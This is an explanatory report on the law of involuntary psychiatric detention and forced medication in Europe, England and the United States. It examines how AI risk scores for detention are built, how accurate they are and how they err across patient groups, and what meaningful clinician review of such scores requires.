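# Human review of AI recommendations for psychiatric detention and medication changes

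## Who decides on detention and forced medication, and where AI enters

Psychiatric detention means holding a person in a psychiatric hospital without their consent. It is also called involuntary hospitalisation or, in the United States, civil commitment. Forced medication means giving someone psychiatric drugs without their consent under legal authority. Most countries allow both. Clinicians make the medical judgement, the law sets the grounds, and a court or tribunal either makes the decision or hears the patient's challenge to it.

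Software can now estimate who will be detained, flag a patient as dangerous, suggest a drug or draft a clinician's report. Here, an "AI output" is anything such software gives the person who must decide, and the "reviewer" is that person. Lawmakers and hospitals usually expect the reviewer to check the output before acting on it. How the reviewer should check it depends on what they must be satisfied of before deciding.

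### The European minimum

Detention laws differ, but most require a mental disorder, a significant risk or need, and no less restrictive way to address it. In Europe, the basic test comes from the case of Frits Winterwerp, a Dutchman. According to the Council of Europe's *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands*, he entered a psychiatric hospital in 1968, and local courts renewed his detention year after year while he insisted that he had no mental illness.

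In a 1979 judgment, the European Court of Human Rights set three conditions for psychiatric detention. Objective medical expertise must reliably show a true mental disorder, the disorder must be of a kind or degree that warrants compulsory confinement, and the confinement stays valid only while the disorder persists. The court added that a state may not detain people simply because their views or behaviour depart from their society's norms.

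The evidence in Winterwerp's case was thin by later standards. The first court order rested on a declaration by a general practitioner who had met him that day, and in several later years the hospital doctor submitted a declaration identical to the previous one. The Court still saw no reason to doubt the medical evidence and held the detention itself lawful, but it found a violation in the lack of a proper court hearing.

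The European Court of Human Rights has added requirements in later judgments, which its staff collected in the research report *Rights of persons in relation to involuntary placement and treatment* (2022). The authorities must obtain a medical expert's opinion before detaining anyone, or immediately afterwards in an emergency. The expert may rely on the file alone only if no other assessment is possible, for instance because the person refuses to attend. The opinion must reflect the person's actual state of mind, and the Court has held that one a year and a half old could not justify detention by itself. If the person has no history of mental disorder, a psychiatrist must make the first assessment. The authorities must also have considered less severe measures and found them insufficient.

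These judgments are relevant to software, although none of them concerned it. A program that works from stored records can at best interpret the file, and a score it calculates today may rest on entries from last year.

### England and Wales

The *Mental Health Act 1983* has two main routes into detention. Section 2 is for assessment and lasts up to 28 days. Section 3 is for treatment and lasts up to six months at first. According to Mental Health Law Online's *Section 3*, it can be renewed for six months and then for a year at a time. Shorter powers apply in emergencies. The NHS's *Mental Health Act* page says certain nurses can stop a hospital patient from leaving for up to six hours, and a doctor can do so for up to 72. The police can hold someone for assessment for 24 hours, which can be extended to 36.

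To be detained under section 3, a patient must have a mental disorder of a nature or degree that makes hospital treatment appropriate. The treatment must be available, necessary for the patient's health or safety or for the protection of others, and impossible to provide without detention. The *Code of Practice*, the official guidance on the Act for England, distinguishes "nature" from "degree". Nature covers the type of disorder, its course and outlook, and the patient's past response to treatment. Degree is how the disorder shows itself now. A program can learn a good deal about nature from old records, but much less about degree.

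Detention normally requires three people to agree. Two doctors each recommend it in writing, and an approved mental health professional (AMHP), often a social worker, decides whether to apply to the hospital. Less often, the patient's nearest relative applies instead. Under sections 11 and 12 of the *Mental Health Act 1983*, both doctors must have examined the patient in person, either together or no more than five days apart. One must be officially approved as a specialist in mental disorder, and if that doctor does not know the patient, the other should if possible be someone who does. The applicant must have seen the patient within the previous 14 days.

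The doctors must also write down why they think detention is necessary, whether there are other ways of dealing with the patient and, if so, why those are not appropriate. Under the *Code of Practice*, they should describe symptoms and behaviour, not just give a diagnosis. They must examine the patient directly and consider all available relevant clinical information, including information held by others. Doctors and AMHPs should reach their decisions independently of each other, and no one, including the local authority the AMHP acts for, may tell the AMHP whether to apply for detention.

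A detained patient can ask a tribunal for discharge. The Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from that tribunal, has held that the Act allows detention only when there is no less restrictive way to provide the assessment or treatment.

Parliament has since rewritten the grounds, but the new ones do not yet apply. The official text of the *Mental Health Act 2025* marks section 5, which contains them, as "Prospective". Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* lists a few provisions that took effect on 18 February 2026, mainly on transfers to hospital and conditional discharge, and reports no known timetable for the other changes to the 1983 Act. Mental Health Law Online's *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2026* (2026) records that two further sections, on the human rights duties of some private care providers and on the duty to notify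 incidents, took effect on 6 April. Law firms disagree about when the rest will follow. Kennedys' *The UK Mental Health Act 2025* puts the first major phase in 2027, while Weatherill, Kingston and Eastwood-Jackson (2025), in *Spotlight on upcoming Mental Health Act changes*, do not expect implementation to begin before 2028 or 2029.

The new wording still matters for AI because it will bring the legal question closer to what risk software estimates. Under the Act's *Grounds for detention and community treatment orders*, decision-makers will ask whether "serious harm may be caused" to the patient or someone else without detention or treatment, and will weigh the "nature, degree and likelihood of the harm". Weatherill and colleagues call this "essentially a risk assessment" and point out that Parliament left serious harm undefined. A risk score may start to look like an answer to the legal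 question, but a score for likelihood covers only part of the test. The reviewer still has to judge how bad the harm would be and whether anything short of detention would prevent it.

### The United States

Each American state writes its own commitment law. Typically a police officer or clinician can start a short emergency hold without a judge, and a court hearing follows if clinicians want to keep the person longer. The U.S. Supreme Court set the federal constitutional minimum for the strength of the evidence at that hearing in *Addington v. Texas* (1979).

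Frank O'Neal Addington's mother petitioned for his indefinite commitment after his arrest on a charge of "assault by threat" against her. He had been in and out of state hospitals for years. He conceded that he was mentally ill but disputed two psychiatrists' testimony to the jury that he was probably dangerous to himself and to others.

Chief Justice Burger, writing for the Court, treated the standard of proof as a way of dividing the risk of error. In a dispute over money, the two sides share that risk about equally, so the claimant need only show that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal trial, the state carries nearly all of the risk and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. For indefinite commitment, the Court chose an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, without attaching a percentage to it. The Court rejected an equal division of risk because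 the person facing confinement has more to lose than the state. It also rejected the criminal standard, which might be impossible for any state to meet, because dangerousness and the need for treatment depend on how experts interpret the facts, unlike the factual question of whether someone committed an act, and psychiatric diagnosis is fallible.

The Court also reasoned that a wrongful commitment is easier to correct than a wrongful conviction, because "layers of professional review" and the concern of family and friends provide continuous opportunities to correct the error. That argument assumes that each professional assesses the patient independently. If several clinicians in turn approve the same AI output, the patient has not had several independent reviews, which undermines one of the Court's reasons for accepting a lower standard of proof than in criminal cases. *Clear but Unconvincing*,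 an article revisiting *Addington*, criticizes the decision for reasons unrelated to AI. It argues that the Court should have required proof beyond reasonable doubt and left the unreliability of psychiatric opinion to experts and legislatures.

### The objection that no such detention is lawful

Some human rights lawyers reject the whole framework. Article 14 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, says that a disability "shall in no case justify a deprivation of liberty" (reproduced in ESCWA's *Article 14 Liberty and security of person*). The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, counts long-term mental illness as a disability. Its *Guidelines on article 14 of the Convention* (2015) interpret the ban as covering psychiatric detention even where the law adds a test of danger or need for care. Its 2022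 guidelines describe institutionalisation as a form of violence and object to the forced psychotropic medication that comes with it. The committee has also called on Norway to repeal every provision that allows detention based on impairment, according to the Norwegian Human Rights Institution's *Involuntary deprivation of liberty and use of coercive methods*.

States that keep these laws answer that they do not detain anyone for a diagnosis alone. The disorder must come with a serious risk or need, and detention must be the last resort. The European Convention, unlike the UN treaty, expressly permits the lawful detention of "persons of unsound mind", and Chiera's *Healing or Jailing* (2024) treats the two treaties as fundamentally contradictory on this point. The Strasbourg court acknowledged the difference in *Rooman v. Belgium* (2019) and kept to its own reading. *Right to liberty*, by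 MDAC, an advocacy group for people with mental disabilities, describes "intense international debate" and cites comments that Germany and Denmark sent to the committee in 2014.

The disagreement is over whether requiring a second condition, such as danger, removes the discrimination. The committee argues that it does not, because people without a psychiatric diagnosis can be just as dangerous and keep their liberty. If the committee is right, improving how clinicians review AI output cannot make the detention lawful. Software may even strengthen the objection, since a score built from diagnoses and past admissions counts the impairment directly against the person. Courts in Britain and the United States do not accept the committee's conclusion, and clinicians there still make these decisions under the tests above.

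### Why forced medication needs its own justification

Whether a patient may be detained and whether doctors may medicate them against their will are separate legal questions. Detention takes away liberty, while medication acts on the body and mind and can have lasting side effects. The European Court of Human Rights therefore considers detention under Article 5, the right to liberty. It considers involuntary treatment under Article 3, which bans inhuman or degrading treatment, and Article 8, which protects private life, including physical and psychological integrity.

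English law also separates detention from medication. Under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, a scheme for people who lack the capacity to decide about their own care, an authorisation covers confinement but not treatment, according to the *Code of Practice*. An AI output that helped to justify admission is therefore little evidence that a particular drug, at a particular dose, is right for a patient who refuses it. Procedures for forced medication vary, and a reviewer has to apply the one that governs the drug decision.

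### Four ways AI can enter

AI can enter these decisions as a risk flag, a recommendation, a drafted assessment, or an action that goes ahead unless someone stops it. Asking what happens if the reviewer does nothing helps tell them apart.

A program that raises a risk flag marks a patient as likely to become violent, attempt suicide or need admission, perhaps with a number or a coloured alert in the record, but doesn't propose a response. The flag may still determine whose case a crisis team discusses first, or whether anyone asks for a detention assessment at all. If there is an assessment, the doctors arrive already knowing that the patient was flagged as "high risk".

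A recommendation names a course of action, such as admitting the patient or raising a dose. It has no effect until someone adopts it, but it gives the reviewer a position to accept or override. Clinicians may feel they need to explain overriding it but not agreeing with it.

AI-drafted assessments are harder to classify. The program writes text such as a summary of the patient's history or the reasons for detention, and the clinician edits and signs it. English law requires written reasons, which are meant to be evidence that a doctor formed an opinion. A fluent draft can supply those reasons even if the doctor has formed no opinion. It can also leave out a fact in the patient's favour, and someone who reads only the draft would not notice the omission.

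In the fourth form, the program's action goes ahead unless a clinician intervenes in time. It might renew a prescription or refer a patient to another team. English law doesn't allow this when a patient is being detained, because the application must be based on recommendations signed by doctors who have examined the patient. The detention rules contain no such barrier for repeat prescriptions and referrals. *Human Review of Automated Decision*, a text on algorithms in mental health, presents human review as a remedy after the fact whose strength should vary with the setting. Such a remedy comes late for someone who has already spent days on a locked ward or taken an unwanted drug.

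### Rubber-stamping and meaningful review

Rubber-stamping means approving an output without judging the case, and agreement with the software alone does not prove it. One psychiatrist may interview a patient, read the notes, speak to the family and conclude that the software was right, while another just clicks "accept", and their records can look identical. A further danger, according to *Human control of technology*, from the same work on mental health algorithms, is that clinicians will defer to the software even when they disagree with it.

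Human review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority, knowledge, information and time to reach a different decision from the AI's. Authority means that the reviewer can reject the AI's recommendation without asking permission or being penalised. The position of the Approved Mental Health Professional (AMHP) in English law is a good model because nobody may tell the AMHP what to decide, but a hospital could informally undermine that independence by asking staff to explain their decisions only when they disagree with the AI.

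The reviewer has to understand mental disorder and the legal test, as well as what the program predicts and where it tends to fail. Specialist approval under the 1983 Act certifies experience in diagnosing or treating mental disorder, but it was never designed to certify knowledge of the program.

Information means evidence that did not come through the software, which the reviewer gets by seeing the patient in person, reading the underlying records, and talking to people who know the patient. A reviewer who sees only the software's score and summary has little evidence to contradict either.

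Time is perhaps the easiest of the four to lose. *Mental health crisis care* (2026), a report by England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, found that delayed assessments and a shortage of beds can keep people in emergency departments for long periods. Staff under that pressure have good reason to welcome a program that shortens their work, but less time to check it. A reviewer who has all four may still follow a wrong output, so a review is meaningful only if the reviewer departs from the output when it is wrong.

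## What a psychiatric risk score tells the reviewer and what it leaves out

A Danish model is a good example of a psychiatric risk score because its results are published in detail. In *Predicting involuntary admission following inpatient psychiatric treatment using machine learning*, Perfalk, Damgaard and colleagues (2024) used hospital records to predict detention after a voluntary stay. They knew of no earlier model that did this from routine electronic records.

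### From health record to score

The study used the records of adults who had contact with the public psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between 2013 and 2021. On the day a patient leaves hospital after a voluntary stay, the model predicts whether an involuntary admission will start within the next 180 days. The records already showed what had happened after each discharge. The researchers trained the model on 85% of the roughly 50,000 discharges and tested it on the rest, with no patient in both groups.

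For each discharge, the program received 1,828 predictors, which are facts calculated from the record up to that day. 694 came from structured entries such as age, diagnoses, drugs, blood tests, suicide risk ratings and earlier restraint or forced medication, and the other 1,134 came from the clinicians' notes. One method counted words and phrases in the notes, giving more weight to rarer ones, and another turned passages into lists of numbers that roughly capture their meaning. The best model, an XGBoost model, combined the predictors using a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. The model produces a probability for each patient, and the program flags patients above a cut-off chosen by whoever runs it.

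On the test data, the model had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.84. This means that if one discharge that led to detention and one that did not were each picked at random, there would be an 84% chance that the model had given the higher score to the one that led to detention. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. During training, a version that used only age, sex and diagnoses reached 0.64, against 0.79 for the full set of predictors, so the finer detail in the record helps.

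Some of that detail makes clinical sense. Influential words in the notes included "police", "self-harm" and "ECT" (electroconvulsive therapy, a treatment mostly for very severe illness). A blood test for paracetamol also ranked high, probably because it often follows an overdose. Other predictors are odder. In a simpler model that the team built for comparison, the word "Thursday" lowered the score. The main model's ranking covers all patients together and doesn't show whether a predictor raises or lowers the score, so a reviewer who learns that "woman" is an influential word can't tell how it affected a particular patient's score.

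### What a flag is worth

The AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients. A reviewer can't work out from it alone how many flags are right, because that also depends on how rare the event is and where the cut-off lies. In the Danish test data, detention followed 4.6% of discharges. The table converts the results of Perfalk and colleagues into numbers per 1,000 discharges at four possible cut-offs.

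| Share of discharges flagged | Flags | Flags followed by detention | Flags not followed by detention | Unflagged discharges followed by detention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 41 |
| 5% | 50 | 18 | 32 | 28 |
| 10% | 100 | 24 | 76 | 22 |
| 20% | 200 | 34 | 166 | 12 |

At the 5% cut-off, the study's main example, about 18 of the 50 flags are right, a positive predictive value of 36%. The model catches 18 of the 46 discharges that were followed by detention, a sensitivity of 39%. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. When the model flags only the top 1%, about half of the flags are still wrong, and it misses nearly nine in ten of the discharges that were followed by detention.

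Percentages that sound reassuring should be compared with the base rate. *Artificial intelligence can predict involuntary admission and pave the way for prevention*, Aarhus University's announcement of the study, reports that about 97 of every 100 patients identified as low risk will not be admitted involuntarily. That is true, but the figure for all discharges is about 95, so a low score is weak evidence that a patient is safe. At the 5% cut-off, the model classifies 94% of discharges correctly, slightly fewer than a program that never flagged anybody would. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when the event is this rare.

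Two models with nearly the same AUROC can also perform differently in use. The simpler comparison model's AUROC was 0.83, just 0.01 below the main model's, but at the 5% cut-off it flagged 27% of the separate detentions at least once, while the main model flagged 36%. *Predicting patient outcomes in psychiatric hospitals with routine data* (Wolff, Gary and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar problem in Germany. The AUROC made its models for crisis intervention and one-to-one observation look better than they were, and too few of their flags were correct for the models to be useful on a ward.

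Whether 32 wrong flags out of 50 is acceptable depends on what staff do with a flag. Perfalk and colleagues suggest offering flagged patients closer outpatient care or a crisis plan, in which patients set out in advance what should happen if they become ill again. They do not propose detaining anyone. Among the detentions the model correctly predicted, the median time from first flag to admission was 70 days, which leaves time for such help. There is some evidence that crisis plans work. A Dutch clinical guideline, Richtlijnendatabase's *Verplichte zorg in de ggz*, concludes that tools of this kind, which let patients direct their own care, reduce compulsory admissions by a clinically relevant amount.

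An unnecessary crisis plan does a patient little harm, but an unnecessary detention takes away their liberty. The researchers accounted for this difference by limiting their analysis of the model's usefulness to actions worth taking when the risk of detention is 20% or less. A hospital that used the flags to justify detention would be relying on a positive predictive value of 36%, which falls short even of "more likely than not", the standard that the U.S. Supreme Court thought too weak for indefinite commitment.

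The highest probabilities are also the least certain, because the researchers had too few patients with predicted risks above 20% to make a stable comparison with what happened. The model makes no prediction for anyone detained in the previous two years. The team left those patients out because clinicians already know they are at risk and would tire of alerts about them. A patient who was detained last year will therefore have no flag on the screen, which a hurried reviewer could easily mistake for low risk.

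### Past detentions as the answer key

No database lists everyone who truly met the legal test for detention, so the Danish researchers trained their model on records of whom clinicians had detained. This is often called a label problem because the "label", the answer the program learns to reproduce, differs from what the reviewer wants to know.

The model predicts the start of an involuntary admission, which depends on the patient's choices, clinicians' habits and local services as well as on illness. If two patients are equally ill, and one agrees to go into hospital while the other refuses and is detained, only the second counts as a positive case. A person in danger whom nobody assessed counts as a negative. A detention that a court later ends as unlawful still counts as a positive.

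Using Swiss data, Silva, Gholam and colleagues (2021) found in *Predicting involuntary hospitalization in psychiatry* that three pieces of information were enough to estimate the chance of an involuntary admission. One was who had referred the patient, which is not a symptom. Referrers may differ in how sick their patients are or in how soon they turn to compulsion, and a model trained on the outcome alone cannot separate these explanations.

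The Danish model predicts coercion partly from past coercion. Past detention and past coercion for dangerousness were among its most influential predictors. If staff had detained some group too readily, the model would tend to give that group higher scores, and it would look accurate as long as staff kept doing so. Testing it on more records from the same hospitals would not expose the mistake. Using the scores in detention decisions would make the problem worse, because flagging a patient could help cause the detention that then counts as a correct prediction.

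Past detention is still a useful label, because clinicians examined the patients they detained and their decisions carry information about illness and danger. It is the right label for deciding whom to offer a crisis plan, since the plan is meant to prevent detention. But using the score to decide whether to detain someone is a problem, because the reviewer needs to know whether this patient should be detained, and the score only estimates how often similar patients were detained.

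The score covers only part of the legal test, and it also goes out of date. The Danish model calculates it once, at discharge. If the patient has a crisis ten weeks later, the score won't reflect anything that has changed since then, such as whether the patient has stopped taking medication or moved in with a supportive relative.

### A Dutch model with far fewer false alarms

A newer model from the Netherlands appears to do much better. *Development of a machine learning model for predicting compulsory psychiatric care* (2025) reports a precision (positive predictive value) of 0.91 and a recall (sensitivity) of just over 50% at 60 days before compulsory care began. When the Danish model flags 10% of discharges, it reaches a similar sensitivity, but only 24% of its flags are right.

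The comparison may be misleading, because precision depends on how common the outcome is among the people tested. Researchers who study rare events sometimes build a sample with a much higher proportion of positive cases than a clinic would see. The abstract of the Dutch study doesn't give this proportion for its test sample, and knowing it could change how the result should be interpreted.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of the people in the test went on to compulsory care. Out of 1,000 people, a model with 50% sensitivity would correctly flag 250 of the 500 who did. A precision of 0.91 would mean about 25 wrong flags among the other 500, or 5%. If the same model were used where only 46 people in 1,000 go on to compulsory care, as in Denmark, it would produce 23 correct flags and about 48 wrong ones, so only about one flag in three would be right. But if the researchers measured the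 0.91 at the true rate of compulsory care in their institution, the model would be far better than the Danish one. A hospital thinking of buying such a tool should first ask what share of the people in the test went on to compulsory care.

The two models also cover different patients. Earlier compulsory care was the strongest predictor in the Dutch model, whereas Perfalk and colleagues excluded people with a recent detention from the Danish one. When they put those people back in, the AUROC in their training data rose from 0.79 to 0.91. Some of the Dutch model's success may therefore come from identifying patients whom clinicians already know to be at risk. The models may also predict different outcomes, since Dutch law allows compulsory care both in and outside hospital.

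### Different errors for different patients

Overall figures can hide large differences between groups. In *Advancing Psychiatric Safety With the Predictive Risk Identification for Mental Health Events*, Dolatabadi, Tamayo Velasquez and colleagues tested the PRIME tool on records from the Waypoint Centre, a psychiatric hospital in Ontario, Canada. PRIME uses up to a week of records to estimate whether someone already in hospital will have an adverse event, such as self-harm or violence, in the next 24 hours, and does not predict detention.

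On records from 2024, PRIME's AUROC was 0.83, almost the same as the Danish model's. Its sensitivity was 0.30, down from around 0.75 in tests on earlier records, so it missed about seven in ten events. It missed 62% of events among White patients, compared with 84% among Black patients and among First Nations patients (members of one of Canada's Indigenous groups).

These subgroup figures are rough because the 2024 data included only 73 Black and 19 First Nations patients. The researchers think the gap probably arose because the training data contained too few people from either group. They report sensitivity and AUROC by subgroup but not positive predictive value, so readers can't tell whether a flag is more or less likely to be right for a Black patient than for a White patient.

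At the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health (CAMH) in Toronto, the error ran in the opposite direction, but there hospital staff rated the risk. In a study described in Psychiatric News (2024), Christoffer Dharma and colleagues compared staff ratings with later violence across 12,650 stays by 7,424 patients. Before adjustment for other factors, patients whom staff rated as high risk but who did not become violent were more likely to be Black, Indigenous or Middle Eastern. Staff ratings were also less accurate for people who arrived with the police or had unstable housing. Some apparent false alarms may be cases in which a high rating led staff to calm a situation before anyone got hurt. But this would explain the whole pattern only if prevention worked better for some ethnic groups than for others.

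Human errors of this kind can become inputs to software. AJMC's *Black Youths Overlabeled High Risk in Mental Health Emergencies* reports that in a children's emergency department, Black youths were more likely than White youths to have a high-aggression flag in their record despite similar scores on an assessment of aggression. Flags can stay in a record for years, and a later model may use them as predictors.

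Reviewers cannot rely on one correction for every tool. Trusting high scores less when the patient is Black might seem sensible after the CAMH study, but it could make things worse with PRIME, whose known weakness is missing events among Black patients. Treating every low score for a Black patient as too low would add to the kind of over-rating found at CAMH. Either rule would also judge an individual by a group average. A reviewer needs separate rates of missed events and false alarms for the tool and hospital in question, and still has to examine the patient.

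It also helps reviewers to know which personal characteristics the program uses. PRIME's inputs include race and sexual orientation, and among its demographic inputs, being heterosexual and being male contributed most. Even a real statistical link may not justify detaining someone.

Error rates also change from one hospital to another. Menger, Spruit and colleagues trained models on clinical notes from two Dutch institutions (*Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment*, 2019). Each model worked reasonably well where it was trained, with AUROCs of 0.797 and 0.764, but significantly worse at the other site. Wolff and colleagues trained models on eight German hospitals at a time, tested them on a ninth and found fairly large differences between sites. Perfalk and colleagues expect their own model to lose accuracy if another hospital uses it unchanged, and they saw some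 decline over time even in Denmark. A hospital therefore has to keep measuring the error rates on its own patients.

### The debate over mandatory suicide scores

American psychiatrists have been arguing over whether hospitals should have to use such scores. In the 2026 National Psychiatry Resident Debate competition, doctors training in psychiatry debated whether accrediting bodies should require AI to sort emergency patients by suicide risk. Psychiatric Times' *Should Accrediting Bodies Require AI for Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings?* sets out the arguments for and against.

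Supporters of risk scores point out that clinicians predict suicide attempts poorly on their own. In a study of nearly 90,000 patients, clinicians' estimates had an AUROC of 0.60 in the emergency department, and adding a machine-learning model raised it to 0.76. The patients came from 12 hospitals in the Boston area, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Machine learning models boost clinicians’ ability to predict suicide risk, study finds*. Supporters add that hospitals already have to use validated suicide screening, and that a program can read a whole record when a busy doctor cannot.

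REACH-VET, run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, identifies the 0.1% of veterans at highest predicted risk of suicide so that staff can contact them, plan for their safety and coordinate their care. After adjustment for differences between the groups compared, documented suicide attempts were 5% lower with the programme. That is a modest effect, and the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

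Opponents of suicide prediction models argue that when suicide attempts are rare, even a fairly accurate model can be wrong about most of the people it flags. If 10 of 1,000 patients will attempt suicide, a model that correctly identifies 90% of those who will and 90% of those who won't flags 9 of the 10 but also wrongly flags 99 others, so only 8.3% of its flags are right. In an emergency department, opponents say, those 99 people could face stigma or an involuntary hold. They also cite an assessment of 23 reviews of suicide prediction models that rated only 4% of the reviews as highly rigorous, and they warn that a doctor who dismisses a mandatory alert may take on extra legal risk.

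Each side also has a weaker argument. Opponents' claim that AI "hallucinates" up to 94% of the time comes from a study of how AI search tools cite news, which has little to do with a model that calculates risk from health records. Supporters argue that bias is easier to find and correct in software than in clinicians. Their example is a commercial program that used health costs as a stand-in for illness and so underestimated the needs of people who had received less care. Researchers improved it by switching to direct measures of illness, such as the number of chronic conditions. That fix depended on having a better measure available, and there is no obvious one for detention.

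The two sides' evidence conflicts less than it seems to. Evidence from REACH-VET supports using a score to decide whom to contact, where a false alarm may mean an unneeded phone call, but it does not support using one to decide whom to detain. Opponents want randomised trials in emergency departments before any mandate, and they have the better case, at least where a flag could lead to detention.

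In England, the 2022 self-harm guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells staff not to use risk assessment tools and scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. NHS England's 2025 guidance, *Staying safe from suicide*, also rejects sorting patients into low, medium and high risk. It asks clinicians to work out with each patient what is making them unsafe and what would help. These documents make it hard to defend a decision there that rests on a suicide score. Because they deal with suicide and self-harm, they don't settle how to use a model that predicts violence or detention.

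### What is in use

Most of these models have not reached patients. Perfalk and colleagues argued in 2024 that hospitals could consider using theirs, and PRIME's next step is a pilot. Dolatabadi and colleagues write that no predictive alerting tools based on machine learning are in use in mental health settings. That claim is too broad if it includes REACH-VET, although that tool prompts outreach and does not warn ward staff about the next 24 hours.

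The Central Denmark Region has gone further with a different model, which predicts mechanical restraint (the use of belts to hold a patient down). In late 2024, Perfalk and colleagues reported that the region was putting a tool based on this model into clinical practice to reduce risk. Restraint is a staff decision, as detention is, so the label problem applies here too. There is still little evidence on what happens once clinicians have such tools. An evidence summary by Waypoint Centre (2026) found few studies of AI-supported assessment in real-world use.

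Nurses on many wards score risk without AI, using short checklists such as the Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression (DASA). Its seven items include irritability and verbal threats. On Waypoint's records, DASA had an AUROC of 0.61 and PRIME had 0.81, but the comparison favoured PRIME because it included self-harm and other events that DASA was never meant to predict.

Reviewers may soon see checklist scores alongside software risk scores, and they could then count the same evidence twice. The Brøset Violence Checklist, another short ward scale, was among the most influential predictors in the Danish detention model. If a patient scores high on both, the two scores may look like independent warnings, even though the checklist contributed to the model's score.

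## How clinicians decide alone and how AI advice moves them

Psychiatrists disagreed about whom to detain long before they had risk scores from software. Researchers usually study this disagreement with vignettes, short written descriptions of a patient, so that every participant judges the same case. *Decision making in psychiatric civil commitment*, a 1991 experiment, used them with psychiatrists in Ontario. In *Psychiatrists' Attitudes Toward Involuntary Hospitalization*, a survey of 432 psychiatrists in Illinois, recommendations to detain rose with the risk of harm but also varied with the diagnosis. *An Experimental Investigation of Factors that Influence Clinicians’ Decisions to Hospitalize* found that clinicians differed considerably in how they rated a patient's suicide risk and in whom they would admit.

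### Which psychiatrists tend to detain

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Lavie, Lee and Jacobson (2026), in *Identifying psychiatrist characteristics associated with likelihood of recommending involuntary hospitalization*. They asked 246 psychiatrists and trainees at eight American university departments whether they would admit or discharge the patients in eight emergency vignettes. Two cases had obvious answers, and only one participant got one of them wrong. In five of the harder cases, participants would have detained 48% of the patients on average, but some would have detained none and others all five.

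Each score was based on only five yes-or-no answers, and coin tosses would have spread the scores almost as widely (a standard deviation of 0.22, against the 0.25 observed). The spread alone therefore doesn't prove that some psychiatrists have a lower threshold for detention than others. The pattern in the scores is better evidence. Participants in the Northeast and Southeast detained more than those elsewhere. Among fully trained psychiatrists, those who worked on inpatient wards scored almost a standard deviation higher than those who did not, while those who worked in a round-the-clock psychiatric emergency service scored lower than other emergency psychiatrists. Participants also had some idea of their own tendencies, since those who thought they admitted patients more readily than their colleagues tended to score higher.

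Attitudes were also modestly correlated with detention decisions. Fully trained psychiatrists detained more often if they believed that involuntary admission helps patients (a correlation of 0.32) or held more paternalistic views of the doctor's role (0.26). Trainees who worried more about patients after discharge also detained more often (0.20). Gender, age, ethnicity and years of practice made no detectable difference.

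More senior trainees were more confident in their decisions but no more or less likely to detain. Across the whole sample, confidence was almost unrelated to the tendency to detain. A hospital therefore can't assume that its most confident reviewer has the best threshold for detention, or even a typical one.

The study has the usual weaknesses of a survey. Only 31% of those invited gave usable answers. The respondents all worked at university departments in five states, and nobody's liberty depended on their choices. Differences in state laws and bed supply may explain some of the regional gap. The hard cases had no agreed right answer, so although psychiatrists disagreed, we can't tell from the results who was mistaken.

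### What happens to the patients on whom doctors disagree

A simple comparison of detained and released patients can't reliably show whether detention helps, because doctors detain the people who worry them most. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, got around this problem by studying emergency departments in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh.

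In Pennsylvania, an emergency physician, who need not be a psychiatrist, can detain someone for up to five days. The law requires the examination within two hours of arrival. When a physician becomes free, they take the most urgent patient from a list, so which of the doctors on shift examines a patient is largely a matter of chance. In Psychiatry at the Margins' *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds*, the researchers call the assignment "as good as random". Detention rates varied widely between physicians. A lenient physician, at the 5th percentile, detained 64% of patients, while a strict one, at the 95th, detained 93%. Of the 424 physicians, 46 detained everyone they assessed.

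A hypothetical example shows how this isolates the effect of detention. A strict doctor and a lenient doctor each see 1,000 similar patients. The strict doctor detains 930 and the lenient one 640. If the strict doctor would also detain everyone the lenient one would, their decisions differ for only 290 patients. If eight more of the strict doctor's patients are later charged with a violent crime, those eight must come from the 290, so detention raised the risk in that group by about 2.8 percentage points. The actual analysis, an instrumental variable design, does this across all the physicians at once. It compares patients who came to the same hospital at similar times and measures each physician's strictness from their decisions about other patients.

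The researchers call patients "judgment calls" if some physicians would detain them and others would release them. They estimate that these patients made up 43% of 16,630 first-time evaluations between June 2014 and the end of 2023. For this group, they estimate that detention nearly doubled two harms it was supposed to prevent. It raised the share charged with a violent crime within three months from 3.3% to 5.9%, and the share who died by suicide or overdose from 1.1% to 2.1%.

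Emanuel and colleagues suspect that detention disrupted people's lives without connecting them to better care. Earnings fell by about $1,100 in the quarter after the evaluation, and homeless shelter use rose among people who had not recently stayed in one. Use of outpatient care did not rise. These findings fit the explanation but don't prove that lost work or housing caused the deaths and charges.

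The design assumes that the choice of physician affects the patient only through the decision to detain, an assumption nobody can test directly. Lenient doctors might also be better at calming people or planning for their safety, in which case a good outcome would be partly due to that help rather than to release. The problem seems limited, because a separate team treats patients on the ward and patients' recorded characteristics did not predict how strict their physician would be. The method also assumes that strict and lenient doctors broadly agree on which patients are more worrying, and the data are consistent with that.

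The results don't cover people whom every physician would detain, children, people over 65 or anyone evaluated before. Allegheny County detained 78% of those evaluated, a high rate that the researchers link partly to a fatal shooting at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital in 2012. Where doctors detain fewer people, the borderline patients may be sicker and may benefit from admission. The outcome measures are also imperfect, since a charge does not establish that someone committed a crime and an overdose is not always a suicide attempt.

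The writer Freddie deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, objects that the researchers lack psychiatric expertise and that no major psychiatric journal had reviewed the work. The first objection doesn't identify an error, but the second is a fair reason to repeat the study elsewhere before any government changes its detention law.

AI advice matters most for borderline patients because it can change the decision. A flag will rarely change what happens to someone whom every doctor would detain. Where doctors disagree, a "high risk" label could lead to detention, and if the findings from Allegheny County hold elsewhere, detaining these patients could do serious harm.

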